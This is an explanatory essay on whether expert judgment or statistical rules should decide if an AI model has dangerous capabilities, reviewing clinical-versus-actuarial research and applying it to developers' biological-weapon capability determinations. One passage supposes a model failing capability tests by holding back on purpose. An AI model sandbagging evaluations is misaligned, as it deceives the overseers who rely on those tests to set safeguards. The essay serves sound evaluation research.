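# Expert Judgment or Statistical Rules for Deciding Whether an AI Model Has Dangerous Capabilities

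## What are clinical and actuarial judgment, and what does an AI capability determination decide?

Clinical and actuarial judgment are two ways of drawing a conclusion from evidence. In clinical judgment, a person weighs the evidence and decides, alone or in discussion with others. Actuarial judgment instead applies a fixed formula derived from records of how similar cases turned out. Researchers have compared the two since the 1920s, mostly for predictions such as whether a prisoner will break parole or how well a student will do at college, and the formula has usually been at least as accurate. The psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* defined the debate. Companies that build AI models now face the same choice of method when they decide whether a new model can do something dangerous, such as help a novice make a biological weapon.

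Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, made one such decision in May 2025, before releasing Claude Opus 4. Its policy required stronger safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background make or obtain biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for the model describes three kinds of evidence. The first was scores on automated tests, including virology tasks and an exercise in evading the checks that DNA-synthesis firms run on orders. The second was expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from a model and report how far they got. The third was uplift trials, which compare how well people do a task with and without a model's help. Anthropic had to combine all of this into one answer, and it concluded that it could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. It released the model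 under the stronger safeguards.

### Collecting evidence and combining it

That decision involved two separate jobs, collecting the evidence and then combining it. Collecting it meant running the tests, briefing the red-teamers and finding participants for the trials. Either job can rely on people's judgment or on a fixed procedure, and the choice for collecting the evidence doesn't determine the choice for combining it.

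| | People combine the evidence | A fixed procedure combines the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| People collect it | Psychiatrists interview a patient and agree on a prognosis at a case conference. Red-teamers probe a model and a committee discusses their reports. | A midwife rates a newborn from 0 to 2 on five signs and adds up the ratings. Red-teamers rate a model's help from 1 to 5, and an average above 3 triggers safeguards. |
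| A fixed procedure collects it | A counselor reads a student's test scores and predicts the student's grades. A committee reads a model's scores on automated tests and decides. | A clerk enters a student's test score and school rank into an equation. Software grades a model's answers and raises a flag above a set score. |

The newborn's total is the Apgar score, which *A Tutorial on Mechanical Decision-Making for Personnel and Educational Selection* (Meijer, Neumann and colleagues, 2020) uses as an example of a very simple rule. The red-teaming average in the same cell is hypothetical, but a developer could use one.

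The research is about the difference between the columns. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, say that the two terms refer to ways of combining data, not to where the data came from. The claim that "rules do better than experts" is therefore about combining data, though it is easily misread as saying that experts have nothing to offer. Meijer and colleagues call experts indispensable, above all for choosing which information should count. A formula can also include subjective impressions, such as a virologist's sense that a model gave unusually good advice, if somebody records them as numbers.

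The table makes the line between the two jobs look sharper than it is. Dawes and colleagues ask whether an expert's overall impression of a patient is a piece of data or the result of combining data. They have no clean answer, since nearly every input to a formula has passed through some human coding. This problem is severe in red-teaming. An expert who talks to a model for days and then rates its general usefulness to a weapons-maker has already combined dozens of observations, and a formula that takes in the rating does only the last step.

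### Clinical, mechanical and actuarial

Clinical judgment, also called holistic judgment, means combining evidence into a conclusion in one's head or by discussion, without a fixed formula. The name comes from clinical psychology, but the method is used in other fields too. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, count case conferences as clinical. Meijer and colleagues point out that a judgment made in the mind remains holistic even when the judge can explain the reasoning. So a developer could publish two hundred careful pages on why its model falls below a threshold, and the decision would still be clinical if people weighed the evidence in their heads.

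A mechanical rule is a fixed procedure that always gives the same conclusion from the same evidence. Grove and Meehl include rules as complex as pattern-recognition software and as simple as one cutoff, "perhaps arbitrarily chosen", on a single measurement.

An example from Meijer and colleagues shows that two entirely mechanical rules can rank the same applicants differently. They invent five applicants for a management job and score each from 1 to 5 on a cognitive test, a conscientiousness scale, a questionnaire about the applicant's past and a structured interview. The simplest rule gives every score the same weight (unit weights) and adds them up. One applicant gets 3.5 + 2 + 3.5 + 4 = 13. Another gets 4 + 4 + 3.5 + 2 = 13.5 and ranks higher. If the employer thinks the test and the interview matter most and doubles both scores, the first applicant's total becomes 7 + 2 + 3.5 + 8 = 20.5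 and the second's becomes 8 + 4 + 3.5 + 4 = 19.5, so the first now ranks higher.

Records of how earlier applicants with such scores performed could settle the disagreement, and a rule based on such records is actuarial. *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), an earlier article by Dawes, Faust and Meehl, sets two requirements for an actuarial conclusion. The conclusion must be automatic, meaning that it follows from the data by a routine fixed in advance, and it must rest on empirically established relations between the data and the outcome.

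In its simplest form, the actuarial method is counting. If *n* past cases have data that match the present case, and the outcome occurred in *m* of them, the estimated probability is *m*/*n*. The rule is to act when *m*/*n* passes a cut-off that reflects how bad each of the two possible errors would be. Where exact matches are too rare, a regression equation does a similar job, using weights estimated from past outcomes. Both approaches assume that the future will be like the past, an assumption that Recht (2025) states openly in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*.

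Recht also gives the tax credit as a good example of a rule that is mechanical but not actuarial. A household qualifies if its income and expenses meet set thresholds. Anyone can apply the rule and get the same result, but the thresholds are not a prediction of anything.

A developer's cut-off can be of this kind. Suppose a committee decides that any model scoring above 80% on a virology test counts as dangerous. Once the committee writes this rule down, it is automatic and meets the first of the 1989 requirements. It fails the second unless somebody has shown that models above 80% help people make pathogens and that models below 80% don't. Without that evidence, the committee has made a clinical judgment in advance, even if software applies it. That may well be worth doing, since the same cut-off then applies to every model and doesn't loosen as a release date approaches. But studies of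 rules built on outcome records are not, without further argument, evidence for a rule built without them.

Researchers use these terms loosely. Meijer and colleagues treat "statistical", "actuarial" and "mechanical" as synonyms, and Grove and Meehl define the mechanical method broadly but then write about "the actuary" throughout. This does little harm in hiring or parole, where people can eventually check a rule against outcomes. The distinction matters more for AI models, because anyone can write a mechanical rule in an afternoon, but an actuarial rule must be based on a record of past outcomes.

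### What makes a comparison fair

Researchers compare two ways of combining evidence by how well each predicts an outcome, called the criterion. In a 1943 study by the psychologist Theodore Sarbin, the criterion was the grades that Minnesota freshmen had earned by the end of their first term. The usual score is the validity coefficient, the correlation between the predictions and the criterion. Predictions that rose and fell exactly in line with the students' grades would have a coefficient of 1, and random guesses would have one near 0.

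Meehl's most important conditions for comparing the two methods, as Dawes and colleagues restate them, are that both should use the same data and that the statistical rule's success should not depend on chance patterns in the cases used to develop it.

The first rule matters because if one side knows more, a difference in accuracy may come from the knowledge and not from the combining. Meehl's description of Sarbin's study in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* shows that it broke this rule. A clerk put each student's high school rank and aptitude test score into an equation. The counselors had both numbers as well as an interviewer's notes, a personality inventory, further tests, an eight-page form that the student had filled out, and an interview of their own. Dawes and colleagues argue that such studies are still informative, but only if the equation wins. The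 counselors' extra information can't explain that result. If the counselors win, nobody can tell whether they combined the evidence better or just knew something that the equation lacked. The same doubt would apply to any comparison between a formula that uses a model's test scores and a committee whose members have spent weeks using the model.

The second ground rule guards against overfitting. A formula that someone fits to a set of cases will partly fit the accidents of that set, and it will look better on those cases than on any others. Dawes and colleagues give a standard correction that shows how large the illusion can be. With *k* predictors and *n* cases, predictors made of pure noise would on average seem to explain a share *k*/(*n* − 1) of the variation in outcomes. An observed share *R*² therefore shrinks to

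(*R*² − *k*/(*n* − 1)) / (1 − *k*/(*n* − 1)).

Suppose a developer fits a formula with five test scores to the record of 21 past models. Noise alone would make the formula appear to explain 5/20, or a quarter, of the variation, and a formula that appeared to explain 40% would really explain about 20%. The cleanest protection is to test the formula on new cases that were not used to build it. Sarbin's clerk, for example, used an equation from an earlier group of students. Unit weights also avoid the problem because they are not fitted to data, and a very large sample makes it negligible.

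Grove and Meehl also count only studies in which both methods judge the same cases. They exclude comparisons in which clinicians could "reserve judgment" on some people while the formula had to judge everyone, because the clinicians might have skipped the hard cases. In Recht's reading, Meehl's claim covers problems with a small set of possible outcomes and a fixed collection of data, and Meehl thought clinical expertise was indispensable for open-ended questions.

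### What a capability determination decides

Whether a model has crossed a capability threshold appears to be a small question of this kind. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's policy or a law calls for stronger safeguards. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold is the ability to meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesize a known chemical or biological weapon. A higher threshold, CB-2, is the ability to substitute for the rare expert talent needed to develop a novel weapon. A capability determination is the recorded decision on whether a model has reached a threshold. Anthropic determined that Claude Mythos 5.1, a 2026 model, had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and held this view "with some uncertainty".

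An AI capability determination concerns what would happen if a person of a certain skill tried to build a weapon with the model's help and no safeguards in the way, compared with the same person trying without the model. It is not a forecast that anyone will build one. When counselors predict freshman grades, their predictions can be checked against the actual grades at the end of the term. Checking a capability determination in the same way would require an experiment that, for good reasons, nobody is going to run.

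The determination is also distinct from the decision about safeguards, although it is supposed to drive that decision. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a forum post from 2026, notes that Anthropic applied safeguards for both CB-1 and CB-2 to the earlier Claude Mythos 5, although it found that the model met only CB-1.

Much of the evidence comes from tests, which can be uninformative if they are saturated or novel. Models score so near the maximum on a saturated test that it no longer distinguishes between them or rules out a capability. Question-and-answer biology tests from the biosecurity group SecureBio roughly reached that point in April 2026, when a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 outscored every human expert. The tests could then no longer show that the model knew less than the experts. A novel test has no history linking its scores to real-world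 outcomes. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* mentions an RNA sequence design task that first appeared in an Anthropic system card in May 2026, when there was no record of what earlier models with a given score had made possible. Models are improving so quickly that a test may become saturated before anyone has gathered that history.

These weaknesses undermine a finding of "not crossed" more than a finding of "crossed". One clear demonstration is enough to show that a model can do something, but to show that it can't, testers need grounds for believing that no user would get it to succeed, whatever their prompts, tools or patience. A model may fail at something it can do because the tester prompted it badly or gave up early, or because the model refused or held back on purpose. Even without these problems, 30 failures in 30 independent attempts are still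 compatible with a true success rate of nearly 10% at the usual 95% confidence level, and a determined attacker can try more than 30 times.

Showing that a model has a dangerous capability is not easy either, because tests measure it only indirectly. A top score on virology questions proves only that a model can answer virology questions. When a model saturates a test, its developer can't rule out the dangerous capability but hasn't shown that the model has it. Anthropic was in this position with Claude Opus 4. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an article by Ho and Berg for the research group Epoch AI, quotes the company's conclusion that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible". ASL-3 is Anthropic's name for the safety level it went on to apply. The yes-or-no question therefore has a third answer, "can't rule it out". This answer resembles the reserved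 judgments that Grove and Meehl excluded from their comparison, except that the developer applies safeguards as if the answer were yes.

An unqualified finding that a model lacks a dangerous capability has to rest on evidence of the model failing. According to MCNAIR, most of the case that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2 depended on its failure to supply strategic judgment, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical guidance in red-teaming exercises. Such failures become rarer as models improve. Anthropic had already called its CB-2 finding for Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models.

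## How strong is the evidence that rules beat experts?

Researchers have compared rules with experts in well over a hundred studies, and the rules have rarely done worse. The typical result is a tie or a modest advantage for the rule. Clear wins for experts are rare in research on psychology, parole and hiring, the fields where rules became known for beating experts, but recent reviews of medical studies include quite a few.

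### The best-known comparisons

The earliest comparison Meehl found was a 1928 study by the sociologist Ernest Burgess of men paroled from Illinois prisons. Burgess recorded 21 facts about each man, such as his age, his offense and whether he had ever held a job, and gave a point for each fact that experts considered favorable. The rule was to add up the points. It separated the highest and lowest scorers well. Only one of the 68 men with at least 16 points committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

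Prison psychiatrists had also sorted the men into likely violators, unlikely violators and uncertain cases, and Recht gives the results for two of the psychiatrists. Of the men the first psychiatrist expected to keep parole, 85% did so, compared with 80% for the second and 86% for Burgess's tally with a cut-off of ten points. Of the men the first expected to violate parole, 30% did so, compared with 51% for both the second and the tally. The tally was therefore clearly better than the first psychiatrist at predicting violations and better than the second at predicting successes, and otherwise performed about the same.

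The psychiatrists had the advantage of reserving judgment on a sizable share of the men, while the tally classified everyone. Accounts of the study also differ. Recht describes 1,000 men and two psychiatrists, but Grove and Meehl describe 3,000 men and three psychiatrists. In Grove and Meehl's account, the psychiatrists were slightly better than the tally at predicting success and much worse at predicting failure.

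A 1941 study by Wittman, which Grove and Meehl also describe, found a much larger advantage for the rule. Psychiatric staff predicted how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Wittman's scale added up 30 weighted ratings from each patient's history and examination. Some of the ratings were as vague as whether the patient's character was "anal-erotic" or "oral-erotic", and Wittman chose the weights by judgment, based on earlier research. Over all 343 patients, the published figures work out to about 81% correct for the scale and 45% for the psychiatrists. Grove and Meehl suspect that the staff who rated the outcomes were influenced by knowing the psychiatrists' predictions, which would have made the psychiatrists look more accurate.

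In the 1960s the psychologist Lewis Goldberg tested a rule for telling psychotic patients from neurotic ones by their scores on the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a long true-or-false questionnaire. The rule adds three of the scores, subtracts two others and classifies the patient as psychotic if the result is 45 or more. Dawes, Faust and Meehl report in their 1989 article that the rule was right about 70% of 861 new profiles from seven hospitals and clinics. The 29 human judges averaged 62%, and the best judge reached 67%. In three of the seven settings, however, the rule was no better than the judges.

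Some of the judges were new to the questionnaire, so lack of practice could have explained the gap. A follow-up study therefore gave judges training profiles with the correct diagnosis on the back. After 4,000 practice judgments, none of them had reached 70% on the test cases. (Goldberg also built formulas that imitated the judges, which bear on why rules win.)

Dawes and colleagues also describe a 1984 study by Leli and Filskov on diagnosing progressive brain dysfunction from intelligence tests. A rule derived from one set of patients classified 83% of a new set correctly. Using the same data, inexperienced clinicians classified 63% correctly and experienced clinicians 58%.

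Hillel Einhorn's 1972 study of Hodgkin's disease shows that collecting evidence and combining it are different skills. Three pathologists, one of them an international authority, examined biopsy slides from 193 patients. They rated nine features of each slide and then gave an overall rating of severity. All the patients later died, so Einhorn knew how long each had lived. The overall ratings had almost no relation to survival. Einhorn then fitted formulas to the nine separate ratings for the first 100 patients. These formulas predicted survival among the other 93 modestly but better than chance, so the separate ratings contained information about survival that the pathologists' overall ratings largely missed.

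This is probably the most relevant of the classic studies for AI developers, because red-teamers also produce both detailed observations and an overall impression. But Einhorn could find the useful weights only because he knew how long 100 patients had survived.

### What the reviews found

Reviews are better evidence than a few striking studies, which anyone can select to make a case. Meehl's 1954 book covered about 20 comparisons. The statistical method was at least as accurate as the clinicians in all of them, after a later correction changed the clinicians' only win to a tie. Sawyer's 1966 review covered 45 studies, including some in which clinicians had interviews that the formula lacked, and still found no advantage in having clinicians combine the information. These reviews counted wins and ties and did not estimate an average gain. In Grove and Meehl's rough summary of the studies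 up to about 1970, the rule was significantly better in three fifths and about equal in two fifths.

The largest review, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), covered 136 studies with 617 comparisons, on outcomes ranging from medical diagnoses to business bankruptcies. On average, the rules were about 10% more accurate than the experts. Depending on the analysis, rules did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and experts in 6% to 16%.

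People often quote only the end of those ranges most favorable to rules. It comes from the analysis Grove and Meehl describe, which counted each study once, using the median difference between the rule and the experts. They called a result decisive if the gap was at least as large as that between 50% and 60% correct, or between correlations of 0.50 and 0.57. By that standard, the rule won 64 studies, the experts won 8, and 64 were ties. Some accounts simplify even these results. In his 1996 preface, excerpted in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl puts experts ahead in "not more than 5 percent" of the studies, although 8 out of 136 is 6%. Recht puts the cut-off for a decisive result at about five percentage points, but it was closer to ten, so a "tie" in this review could be a gap of eight or nine points in either direction.

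Still, if the two methods were equally good, each should have had about half of the clear wins, but rules won 64 and experts won 8. Grove and Meehl looked for a field where experts excel, but the eight exceptions didn't cluster in one subject or profession. They attributed the exceptions to chance and to the extra information that experts often had. That's plausible, but eight cases are too few to tell whether this explanation is right or whether experts really are better in a few areas that researchers had each studied only once.

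Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) reviewed 56 years of research on mental health and counseling and found similar results. Recht reports that in their strictest set of 48 comparisons, the statistical method was more accurate in 52%, the two were about equally accurate in 38%, and clinicians were more accurate in 10%. They estimated the average gain in accuracy from using the statistical method at 13%.

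The rules' advantage is probably smaller than that figure suggests. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project*, a later report from the same research program, is about whether experience makes clinicians more accurate. It describes an effect of *d* = 0.12 as a gain of almost 13%. A *d* of 0.12 means that the averages of two groups are 12% of a standard deviation apart. A common conversion turns this into success rates of 53% and 47%, and 53 is about 13% more than 47. If Ægisdóttir and colleagues used the same conversion, the rules' success rate was about six percentage points higher than the clinicians'.

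Rules beat experts by wider margins in hiring. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, by Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues (2013), pooled 25 samples from 17 studies and compared how strongly each method's predictions correlated with the outcomes. It gives two estimates for the rules, because the quality of a formula's weights depends on the data used to set them. The higher estimate assumes enough data to get the weights right. The lower one assumes that an employer takes the weights from one sample and applies them to the next group of applicants.

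| Outcome | Samples | Rule, higher estimate | Rule, lower estimate | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 9 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Advancement at work | 5 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Performance in job training | 2 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Grade point average | 6 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Other academic outcomes | 3 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

For job performance, the higher estimate for the rule is more than 50% above the experts' figure, and the lower one is 43% above it. Kuncel and colleagues calculate that for an employer who hires three applicants in ten, relying on experts reduces the gain in the rate of good hires from the selection process by a quarter. But on the lower estimate, the rule's advantage disappears for two of the five outcomes. Even a correlation of 0.44 leaves about 80% of the variation in job performance unexplained, so the rule is still not a very good predictor.

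The results favor rules more clearly when the samples are counted individually than when they are averaged. Before any correction for overfitting, the rule had the higher correlation in 24 of the 25 samples, though the gap was trivial in two of them. One of those two was the group of women in Sarbin's study of Minnesota freshmen, where the equation's correlation was 0.70 and the counselors' was 0.69, even though the counselors had more information. Among the men, the correlations were 0.45 for the equation and 0.35 for the counselors. Experts did better only in a 1964 study of 38 graduate students, where faculty ratings correlated 0.74 with the students' later achievement, compared with 0.54 for a weighted sum of scores. However, the faculty also had a measure of past achievement that the sum left out.

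Some of the results favoring rules are also weak. In one study, formulas reached correlations of 0.78 and 0.82 with the outcomes of 35 employees, a sample so small that overfitting must account for much of the result. In another comparison, the figures for rules and experts came from separate meta-analyses, and Kuncel and colleagues can't be sure that both were based on the same information.

### Were the comparisons fair to experts?

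Grove and Meehl report that in most of the 136 studies, the experts had all the information the formula had and more, and that the formula never had more than the experts. A lack of information therefore probably doesn't explain why the experts didn't do better. The extra information may not have helped them, since Grove and colleagues found that experts did relatively worse when the evidence included clinical interviews.

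A more serious complaint is that many experiments are unlike real practice. Goldberg's judges, for instance, worked from profiles of test scores and never met the patients. *Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared* (2004), an online notebook on this research, raises the possibility that such results are little guide to how clinicians judge under natural conditions. Its author would like to see clinicians' normal judgments compared with a model's on a representative sample of real cases.

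*Predictive accuracy of surgeon gestalt for adverse postoperative outcomes* (Yang, Mullan and colleagues, 2025), a review of surgeons' predictions, provides some support for this worry. In two of the studies it covers, surgeons estimated the risk of death from written case descriptions, without seeing the patient. Their estimates were the furthest from the actual death rates. In one study they predicted more than twice as many deaths as occurred, and in the other, which had only 30 cases, they predicted about a quarter fewer than occurred. But artificial conditions can't explain the whole pattern, because Wittman's psychiatrists made their predictions at an ordinary diagnostic conference, and the experts in Kuncel's review knew the jobs and the organizations.

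The rules' advantage doesn't seem to come from researchers recruiting weak experts. Grove and Meehl found that neither years of training nor experience made a real difference to how experts did against the rule. The later report on experience found only a small benefit (*d* = 0.12). Replacing novices with veterans would therefore close some of the narrow gaps between experts and rules, but not the wide ones.

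The choice of studies could bias the reviews too. Grove and Meehl left out studies that reported only that the two methods "did not differ significantly", because they gave no figures to pool. Most of these would presumably have counted as ties, so the true share of ties may be higher than the review suggests. Kuncel and colleagues acknowledge that unpublished results could be missing from their review. Both reviews came largely from the University of Minnesota, where Meehl spent his career. This is a reason to give weight to reviews from outside that tradition, though it isn't evidence of bias. Ægisdóttir and colleagues, working elsewhere, found much the same pattern.

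Recht raises a different objection, which is that these studies judge each method by its average result over many cases. If the future resembles the past, Recht argues, a rule designed to do well on average will win almost by definition. An expert who spots one strange and important case in a hundred gets credit for only one case, regardless of its importance. This doesn't make the findings wrong, and a parole board that handles thousands of prisoners has good reason to care about averages. But a high average is less reassuring when a single miss could be catastrophic, such as failing to detect that a model can help someone make a pathogen.

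The evidence is also old. Kuncel and colleagues stopped searching for studies in 2008, and their samples date from 1943 to 2003. The studies in Grove's review start in the 1920s. Some of the formulas would be useless today. Einhorn's, for example, predicted how long people would survive a disease that doctors can now usually treat. It's hard to say whether formulas or experts have improved more since then, because formulas can now draw on far more data and experts have better tests. Medicine is the place to look for an answer, since researchers there have kept comparing the two, often on real patients in ordinary care.

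### Recent medical studies

The newer medical reviews are much less favorable to rules. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (Sanders, Doust and Glasziou, 2015) covers 31 studies of 13 conditions, including blood clots, fractures and throat infections. The review was limited to rules that researchers had tested on patients other than those used to develop them. It compares how many cases of disease each method missed and how many people each method cleared, sparing them further tests or treatment.

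In 36 of the 46 comparisons, the rule and the doctors missed a similar share of cases, and in nine of those 36 the rule also cleared more people. The rule missed more cases in eight comparisons, and raised fewer false alarms in only two of those eight. In the last two comparisons, the rule missed fewer cases but raised more false alarms. Rules were therefore clearly better in nine comparisons and clearly worse in six. Sanders and colleagues conclude that rules are "rarely superior to clinical judgment", but the results are closer to even than that suggests.

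Studies of suspected blood clots in the lung show how a difference in caution can look like a difference in accuracy. In one study of 7,940 emergency patients, doctors judged 68% to be at low risk, and 3.1% of that group had a clot. A standard scoring rule put 69% at low risk, and 3.2% of them had a clot, so the two methods performed about equally well. In another study, of 8,138 patients, doctors put 67% at low risk, and 3.0% of them had a clot. The rule in that study cleared patients only if they had none of its warning signs. Just 1.3% of the people it cleared had a clot, but it cleared only 24% of the patients. It missed fewer clots because it sent far more people for tests. A company could similarly make its capability rule look better than a committee by setting a cut-off so low that nearly every model triggers safeguards.

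Colunga-Lozano, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical judgment shows similar and sometimes superior discrimination*, reviewed 41 studies comparing clinicians and statistical models at predicting how patients would fare. Their main measure was the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome received a higher risk estimate than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. In the 39 studies that examined how well the methods ranked patients, the median AUC was 0.73 for statistical models and 0.71 for clinicians. Of 124 direct comparisons, 47% showed no significant difference, 25% favored the models and 28% favored the clinicians. This is the strongest recent result for experts, and it differs sharply from the 64-to-8 split in favor of statistical rules in Grove's review, but Colunga-Lozano and colleagues rated 39 of the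 41 studies as having a high risk of bias.

The models were better calibrated, meaning their stated risks were closer to what happened, though only four studies compared the two methods on this. Calibration matters for any decision with a threshold. A doctor who ranks patients perfectly but doubles each one's risk still has a perfect AUC, but will treat far too many of them. Surgeons seem to err in this direction. They overestimated the risk of death after an operation in five of the six studies where Yang and colleagues could check.

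Yang's review, which covers 34 studies and 33,657 patients, is also more favorable to rules in general. Scoring tools usually outperformed surgeons. In each of the nine studies that compared predictions of death, at least one tool ranked patients better than the surgeons did. That is a lenient standard, however. One study tried many tools, which made it more likely that at least one would beat the surgeons, and another tested a tool on the same patients its researchers had used to build it.

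In the largest recent comparison, experts and the best rule performed about equally well. *Assessing Risk of Early ICU Admission or Death at Emergency Department Triage* (Bonadia, Cacciamani Fanelli and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 361,927 visits to a hospital in Rome between 2015 and 2024. It compared the urgency levels that nurses assigned on arrival with five standard warning scores calculated later from the same patients' vital signs. About 1.2% of the patients died or entered intensive care within 24 hours. The nurses' urgency levels predicted these outcomes with an AUC of 0.872. The best score had an AUC of 0.875, which was not significantly different, and the other four did significantly worse than the nurses.

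The nurses clearly outperformed even the best score at one practical cut-off. Their top urgency category contained about 15,000 patients and included 59.5% of those who died or needed intensive care. The best score would have had to flag about 24,000 patients to include the same share, which is a big difference for a hospital with limited beds and doctors.

Part of the nurses' success may be circular, because a patient whom a nurse marks as an emergency gets more attention and may be more likely to enter intensive care for that reason. The nurses also had more information, since they saw how ill the patient looked and heard the complaint, while the scores used little beyond vital signs. By contrast, *Comparing In-Hospital Mortality Prediction by Senior Emergency Resident's Judgment and Prognostic Models* suggests that one model's lead over emergency doctors may have come from laboratory results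 that the doctors hadn't yet seen.

Most of the medical studies compare a rule with a doctor or nurse who has examined the patient. That comparison suits a hospital that must choose between them, but it can't show whether the rule or the clinician combines the same evidence better. A fairer test of that would add the clinician's impression to the formula's inputs. Yang and colleagues found that tools of this kind, which use both the surgeon's judgment and a score, predicted best.

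## Why do simple rules win?

Experts judge the same evidence differently on different days, and they tend to weight it badly. These two faults explain much of the advantage of simple rules, and experts seldom get feedback that would correct either. Recht also argues mathematically that, under certain conditions, no expert can beat the best possible rule.

### Inconsistency

A clinician "has his days", as Goldberg put it in *Man versus Model of Man* (1970). Boredom, tiredness, illness and distraction all affect the work, so a clinician who sees the same file twice may rate it differently. The difference has nothing to do with the patient, so on average it makes the ratings less accurate. A formula avoids this error because it gives the same file the same rating every time.

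The lens model, a framework from the psychologist Egon Brunswik, lets researchers work out what this costs. As the Brunswik Society (2025) explains, one side of the lens represents the task and the other represents the person's judgment. Between them are the cues, which are pieces of evidence such as test scores. Each cue is only an imperfect sign of the outcome. Researchers fit two weighted sums to the same cues, one that predicts the outcome as well as possible and one that predicts the judge's ratings. The lens model equation, in the form that Tucker published in 1964, then splits the judge's accuracy into parts:

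*r*ₐ = *G* × *R*ₑ × *R*ₛ + *C* × √(1 − *R*ₑ²) × √(1 − *R*ₛ²)

- *r*ₐ is the judge's accuracy, the correlation between the judge's ratings and the outcomes.
- *R*ₑ is predictability, the correlation between the outcomes and the weighted sum that best predicts them.
- *R*ₛ is consistency, the correlation between the judge's ratings and the weighted sum that best imitates them.
- *G* is matching, the correlation between the two weighted sums. It is high when the judge's weights rank cases in nearly the same order as the best weights.
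- *C* is the correlation between what the two sums leave unexplained. It is positive when the judge notices something real that a weighted sum misses, such as a telling combination of scores or a fact that isn't among the cues.

If predictability is 0.60, consistency is 0.70, matching is 0.85 and *C* is zero, the judge's accuracy is 0.60 × 0.70 × 0.85, or about 0.36. The weighted sum that imitates the judge has a consistency of 1, so its accuracy is 0.60 × 0.85 = 0.51. It uses the judge's own weights and no new information, so the whole gain comes from applying those weights the same way every time. For the judge to equal that accuracy, *C* would have to be about 0.27.

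Values of *C* that high are unusual. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) pooled almost 320,000 judgments on 259 tasks from 78 papers and found an average *C* of 0.05. Matching averaged 0.81, consistency 0.80 and predictability 0.79. The judges' accuracy averaged 0.55, and perfectly consistent copies of them would have averaged 0.64. About four fifths of the tasks were laboratory exercises, many with only two or three cues, so people may do worse at real work. *A Meta-Analysis of Judgment Achievement as Defined by the Lens Model Equation*, which covers 43 tasks in fields such as medicine, business and education, found an average accuracy of 0.42 overall and 0.22 in psychology.

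The word "consistency" is slightly misleading, because *R*ₛ is low both for a judge who wavers and for one who steadily follows a complicated pattern that no weighted sum can imitate. Steady use of a valid pattern raises *C*, so the equation still gives the right total. To measure wavering alone, researchers would have to give judges the same cases twice.

### Copies of judges

Goldberg tested the idea on the 29 psychologists who had tried to tell psychotic from neurotic patients by their questionnaire profiles. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a formula that predicted that person's ratings from the 11 scores in a profile, without using the patients' actual diagnoses. Even so, 25 of the 29 formulas matched the diagnoses better than the psychologists they were based on, and no psychologist beat their own formula by much. When Goldberg built each formula from a tenth of the 861 profiles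 and tested it on the rest, it was still more accurate than the psychologist 72% of the time.

The average gain was small, from a correlation of 0.28 to 0.31, and the lens model equation explains why. On average, matching was 0.68, predictability 0.46, consistency 0.77 and *C* 0.08. The psychologists did see something in the profiles that a weighted sum missed, as clinical lore held. This raised their accuracy by roughly 0.05, but their inconsistency lowered it by about 0.07, so the copies were still slightly more accurate.

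Averaging the psychologists' ratings worked better than copying their judgments with a formula. The mean of all 29 ratings for each patient correlated 0.35 with the diagnoses, compared with 0.31 for the typical formula that copied one psychologist and 0.33 for a formula that copied the mean. Averaging cancels much of each person's random error but keeps whatever insight into patterns the psychologists share, which a weighted sum loses. However, as Goldberg pointed out, averaging requires every expert to judge every case. The psychologists also made their ratings separately, so the result doesn't carry over to a panel that reaches one answer through discussion.

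Other researchers have found much larger gains. In a 1971 study by Wiggins and Kohen, graduate students at the University of Illinois predicted other students' first-year grades from ten facts about each. The average judge's accuracy was 0.33 and the average copy's was 0.50, and every copy beat its judge.

The best-known exception is a 1976 study by Libby, in which 43 bank loan officers tried to pick out the 30 firms that would go bankrupt from a list of 60. The officers were right 74% of the time and their copies 72%. Goldberg then noticed that some of the financial ratios had very lopsided distributions, and after rescaling them found that 72% of the copies beat their officers. Rescaling may well have been right, but it was a technical choice made after the first result, and it changed which side won. The ratio of a firm's assets to its liabilities, used alone, classified 80% of the firms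 correctly, which was better than either the officers or their copies.

*The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) lists the gain or loss in accuracy from copying judges in 35 studies, leaving out studies that gave judges feedback. Most of the gains are below 0.10, and some are losses. Managers who predicted the success of life insurance salesmen were more accurate than their copies by 0.08, and clinicians who estimated IQ from inkblot tests were more accurate by 0.14 and 0.17. Copying makes judgments more consistent, which helps only if the judge's weights are at least roughly right. The pathologists' overall ratings in Einhorn's study were useless, so copying them changed almost nothing (−0.01).

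### Weights

The psychologist Robyn Dawes at first explained these results by arguing that experts follow sound principles but apply them erratically, and that a copy extracts the principles. In a 1972 talk, *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, Dawes withdrew this explanation, saying "I was wrong." If copies succeed because they contain an expert's wisdom, then formulas with arbitrary weights should do worse. To test this, Dawes had a research assistant program a computer to build 10,000 formulas for each task. Each formula gave every cue the correct sign, so that a higher score always counted toward the outcome, but set the size of its weight at random.

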